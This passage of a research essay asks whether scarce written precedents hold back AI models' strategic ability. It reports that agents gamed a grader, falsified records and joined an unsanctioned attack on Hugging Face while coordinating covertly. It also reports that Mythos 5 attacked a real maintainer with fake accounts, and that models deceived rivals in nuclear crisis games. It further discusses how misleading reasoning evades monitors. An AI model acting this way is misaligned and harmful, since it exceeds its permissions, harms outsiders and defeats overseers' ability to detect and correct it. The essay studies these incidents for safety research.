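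Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested strategy by having Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). They played 21 games, and each model faced a copy of itself in one of them. Every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

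The models used deception to compete. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which made it seem reliable. When it chose moderately aggressive actions, it went beyond its announcements 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this pattern in their records of earlier turns but failed to adjust to it.

The models usually predicted one another fairly well. Payne scored actions on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Deadlines caused the worst mistakes. In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won.

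Another weakness was that no model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although the game offered eight ways to do so, from a minimal gesture to surrender. Threats seldom worked, since opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. People often have to give something up to keep power, as Lenin did in 1918 when he surrendered an enormous amount of territory to Germany. Histories describe many such bargains, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain why the models made none.

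This tournament can't show whether the models are better or worse than people, because they played only each other. Claude won 67% of its games, GPT-5.2 won 50% and Gemini 33%, and those figures would average 50% however well or badly the models played. Payne mentions an earlier study that did include people. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive and unable to take proper account of differences between opponents. Rivera and colleagues had found in the same year that several models tended to escalate simpler conflicts. Both studies examined how models behave, which doesn't establish how well they compete, because an aggressive player may win or lose.

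Payne's game was new, so the models are unlikely to have read about its rules or earlier matches, but they had almost certainly read about the ideas behind it. Thomas Schelling's work on threats and Herman Kahn's on the stages of escalation are famous, and the models used concepts from both. The prompts explained little of Kahn's logic, so Payne suggests that the models worked it out from the situation, but they could equally have remembered it.

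The game bears on the scarcity argument because people have written a great deal about how nuclear crises work, but no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war. The models could therefore learn from plenty of theory but had no complete example. They still formed plans, deceived their rivals and exploited reputations. Researchers would have to let human strategists play the same game to find out how well the models did this.

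### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

Two incidents in July 2026 provide a different kind of evidence, because in both, AI agents acted outside an experiment's plan. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the larger one. OpenAI was testing its agents' computer security skills and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

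The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, so they looked for a way to trick the automated grader. They attacked Hugging Face's systems to look for clues about how the grader worked. Agents identified the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined to help the others.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One took charge of dividing up the work and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. The group developed conventions for claiming, pausing or vetoing a job, although these sometimes broke down into conflict. Some agents looked for others with little left to lose and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own results but produce useful information for everyone. METR believes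 the group reached several milestones that one agent of the same ability probably could not have reached alone.

The agents were much worse at working out what they needed to do. Within hours, they found a way to produce the answers the grader would accept. They didn't rely on it because a published paper about the test had led them to expect a further check on how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so according to METR the simple cheat could have worked. Instead, the agents spent days trying to defeat the check they expected, and attacked another company in the process.

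This mistake fits the view that the hardest part of taking power is judging what will decide the outcome. Knowing more history would not have helped the agents, because they lacked one fact about what OpenAI had set up that week. What they had read made things worse, because it described a check that was not actually in place.

### Did the agents need a written precedent?

The agents organised 1,200 copies of themselves on an improvised message board, though they could not have read instructions for doing so. People have written a lot about the parts of that task, such as assigning work, recruiting volunteers and keeping two teams from doing the same job. If a model could take organised action only after reading a detailed account of the whole action, the agents should have failed much earlier. The incident therefore supports the reply that models can combine well-documented skills, at least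 for a few days.

Practice may also have contributed to the agents' organisation. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. METR's investigation did not cover training, so nobody can say how much of the organisation came from reading and how much from earlier attempts. If most of it came from practice, the incident is even stronger evidence against the premise that such skills can be learned only from written examples.

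The agents also had an easier task than human conspirators because they were copies of a few similar models, had the same problem and tended to help one another. More than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack soon after it began, which is more support than a colonel planning a coup can expect from his fellow officers. DORA, the Diplomacy program that learned only by self-play, also cooperated well with copies of itself and badly with everyone else. The July incident shows that AI agents can organise other AI agents, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could win and keep human allies.

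The agents' attempts to hide what they were doing were limited. Several worked on falsifying the records of their actions, and METR found at least 96 falsified records among about 1,300. Those it found were all small tests, but it can't rule out that it missed better ones. The agents tried to fool the grader and seem to have mostly ignored human investigators. They didn't alter their private reasoning, which METR's staff could read. By this measure, the agents were no better at misleading their overseers than at planning.

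The attack slowed on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of its main coordinators. Hugging Face had shut the rest out by the next day. The incident therefore did not test whether such a group could replace its leaders, keep a secret for months, or adapt to people actively trying to stop it.

### The British test

The other incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its agents had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* records 122 attempts by several models. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the company's model Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 attempts, with internet access on and some of its usual safeguards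 off.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Pretending to be several people to pressure a stranger requires some understanding of social influence, and the model did it without anyone suggesting it. AISI (2026) later confirmed that no real-world harm resulted. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in a separate attempt, an agent left written instructions so that agents in other attempts could coordinate with it.

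AISI's researchers then replayed the incident in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person. When they let it continue its task, it attacked every time. Even after they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

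While attacking, Mythos 5 often reasoned on poor grounds that the maintainer must be simulated. For example, it treated a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can get past automated monitors, because the model's notes make its actions look acceptable. They add that, for this reason, a monitor at Anthropic would probably have missed similar conduct in an earlier incident.

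The replays complicate the idea that there is a particular date when models learn to mislead their overseers. Mythos 5 may not have been trying to deceive. Its notes were misleading because its reasoning was bad, but they would still have fooled a monitor that trusted them. Overseers could therefore miss dangerous behaviour even before models become skilled at deception.

In both incidents, the agents were trying to pass a test that would last days at most. Neither group was trying to gain lasting control of anything, so the incidents can't show how well a model would do if it tried.

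### Comparing the abilities

The table includes the formal planning problems described earlier.

| Ability | Compared with | Result | What models could read about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading a stranger in one conversation | Elite debaters and canvassers | AI ahead by about 5 and 6 points | An enormous amount |
| Promoting a false belief in one conversation | The same model defending the truth | No consistent difference | An enormous amount |
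| Shifting opinion covertly over eight weeks | An ordinary chatbot | About 1 percentage point | Less, since accounts of long deceptions are rare |
| Hiding misconduct from developers | No agreed baseline | Small falsifications, with the reasoning left readable | Very little |
| Solving formal planning problems | The best specialised program | 245 problems solved, against 234 | Many explanations of methods |
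| Managing a nuclear crisis | Other models only | Skilful deception, but bad misjudgments under deadlines | Much theory, few real crises |
| Organising hundreds of agents | A single agent | Some extra milestones, but the main goal not reached | Much about human organisations |
| Gaining and keeping power over people | None | Untested | Few detailed, successful accounts |

Only the persuasion experiments include a strong human baseline, and the models beat it. The crisis games and the message board have no such baseline, so the table can't establish that models are worse at strategy than at deception. It does show that models do well on short tasks, such as a conversation or a problem with fixed rules, whether they have to deceive or plan. Their results are weaker on tasks that last days or weeks, in covert persuasion as much as in organisation.

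A single set of results also can't show which ability came first. In 2022, Cicero was already much better at strategy than at persuasion. Persuasion has since improved so quickly that, four years later, general-purpose models out-argue champions, but nobody has tracked strategy against human players as carefully.

### Other explanations for a lag

Even if better tests did find a clear lag, several causes other than scarcity could produce it, though people who make the scarcity argument would take it as support.

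Limited access is one reason a model could look like a poor strategist, however much it knew. A persuasion experiment gives the model the participant and text box it needs, but competing for power requires accounts, money, and contact with the people who matter. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even a superb persuader can't persuade someone it can't reach, and they expect digital platforms to tighten their checks on who is using them.

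Weak long-term memory would have a similar effect. A model can take in the full text of a conversation at once, but not that of a campaign lasting months. On the message board, agents lost recent memories whenever their workspaces were reset, but their posts remained. The board therefore served as a memory for the whole group, which may be part of why the agents achieved more together. Payne's game was designed so that the models' records of their opponents' behaviour faded over time, which could have made their predictions worse.

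Strategy also looks harder than persuasion because it meets human opposition. Participants in the persuasion studies had agreed to talk and had no reason to defeat the model. A rival for power has a reason to defeat it, and will change plans after discovering what it is doing. Two equally skilled systems would get very different scores if one faced volunteers and the other faced rivals.

Finally, a model may be unwilling to do something it is able to do. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, so a test of deception that counted changed minds would have given it a very low score. In Payne's tournament, the same model, with the same training data, lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline and won six out of eight when there was one. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not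 explain the whole change, but the model clearly had abilities that it didn't use in the open-ended games.

An earlier tournament that Payne ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros supports the same conclusion. Language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, one of the most written-about games, in which each player can cooperate with the other or betray them. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when it badly hurt their scores. All of these models had presumably been trained on much the same writing about the game, so the difference probably came from how their developers trained them afterward.

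### What scarcity alone would predict

The explanations can be separated because each implies a different remedy.

| If the lag comes from | It should shrink when researchers provide |
|---|---|
| Too few written examples | Accounts of relevant cases |
| Limited access | More tools, money and contacts |
| Weak long-term memory | Notes that last for the whole task |
| Human opposition | Opponents who don't adapt |
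| Unwillingness | Different instructions or incentives |

If scarcity is the cause, a model's performance should fall as situations become less like anything in the written record, even when they are no harder. It should then recover when the model receives accounts of relevant cases. Both results are needed because models do worse on unfamiliar problems for many reasons, the most common being that such problems are often harder.

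The simplest way to keep the difficulty equal is to change only the names. When the names were changed in the planning experiments, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems, as we would expect if scarce examples limit what models learn, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many as before. So unfamiliar wording seems to be a small problem for the best models. Researchers could test a contest for power the same way, by describing it to some models as a struggle inside a European government and to others as a dispute between invented guilds.

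New names test only part of the argument, however. An AI trying to rule people would face situations with a new structure, such as subordinates who know that their leader can copy itself. Changing the rules in this way could make the game harder as well as less familiar. A program that has learned only by self-play can measure the difference, because it has read nothing and neither version is more familiar to it. The effect of scarcity would then be

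(model's score, familiar rules − model's score, new rules) − (program's score, familiar rules − program's score, new rules).

Suppose the language model wins 60% of games under familiar rules and 40% under new ones, while the self-play program wins 50% and 45% against the same opponents. The self-play program's 5-point drop reflects the greater difficulty of the new rules, so scarcity might explain the other 15 points of the model's 20-point drop. If the model then reads a hundred accounts of games played under the new rules and wins 52%, it has recovered 12 of those 15 points. That would be strong evidence for the scarcity argument, but it would also show that someone could remove most of the handicap by supplying a hundred accounts. Small models whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data recovered in much the same way when researchers gave them the relevant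 summaries.

Political forecasting offers a version with real events. Models and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, could estimate the chances of coups, resignations and election results that happen after the models' training ends. A standard way to score such estimates is

(*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 80% earns 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers could choose questions about well-documented and poorly documented countries that superforecasters find equally difficult when everyone has the same background file. Scarcity predicts that models will do worse on the poorly documented countries and catch up once they receive a longer file.

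Forecasting tests only judgment, but a planner also has to act on that judgment. Running a business over several months would test both. Byrnes's version of this test, in which the business must reach a billion dollars a year without human help, requires much more than any game described here.

Each of these tests would also need a comparison in which the model reads equally long accounts of unrelated conflicts, because reading about any struggle might make it plan more carefully or be more willing to compete. If unrelated accounts helped as much as relevant ones, then a lack of precedents was not limiting the model.
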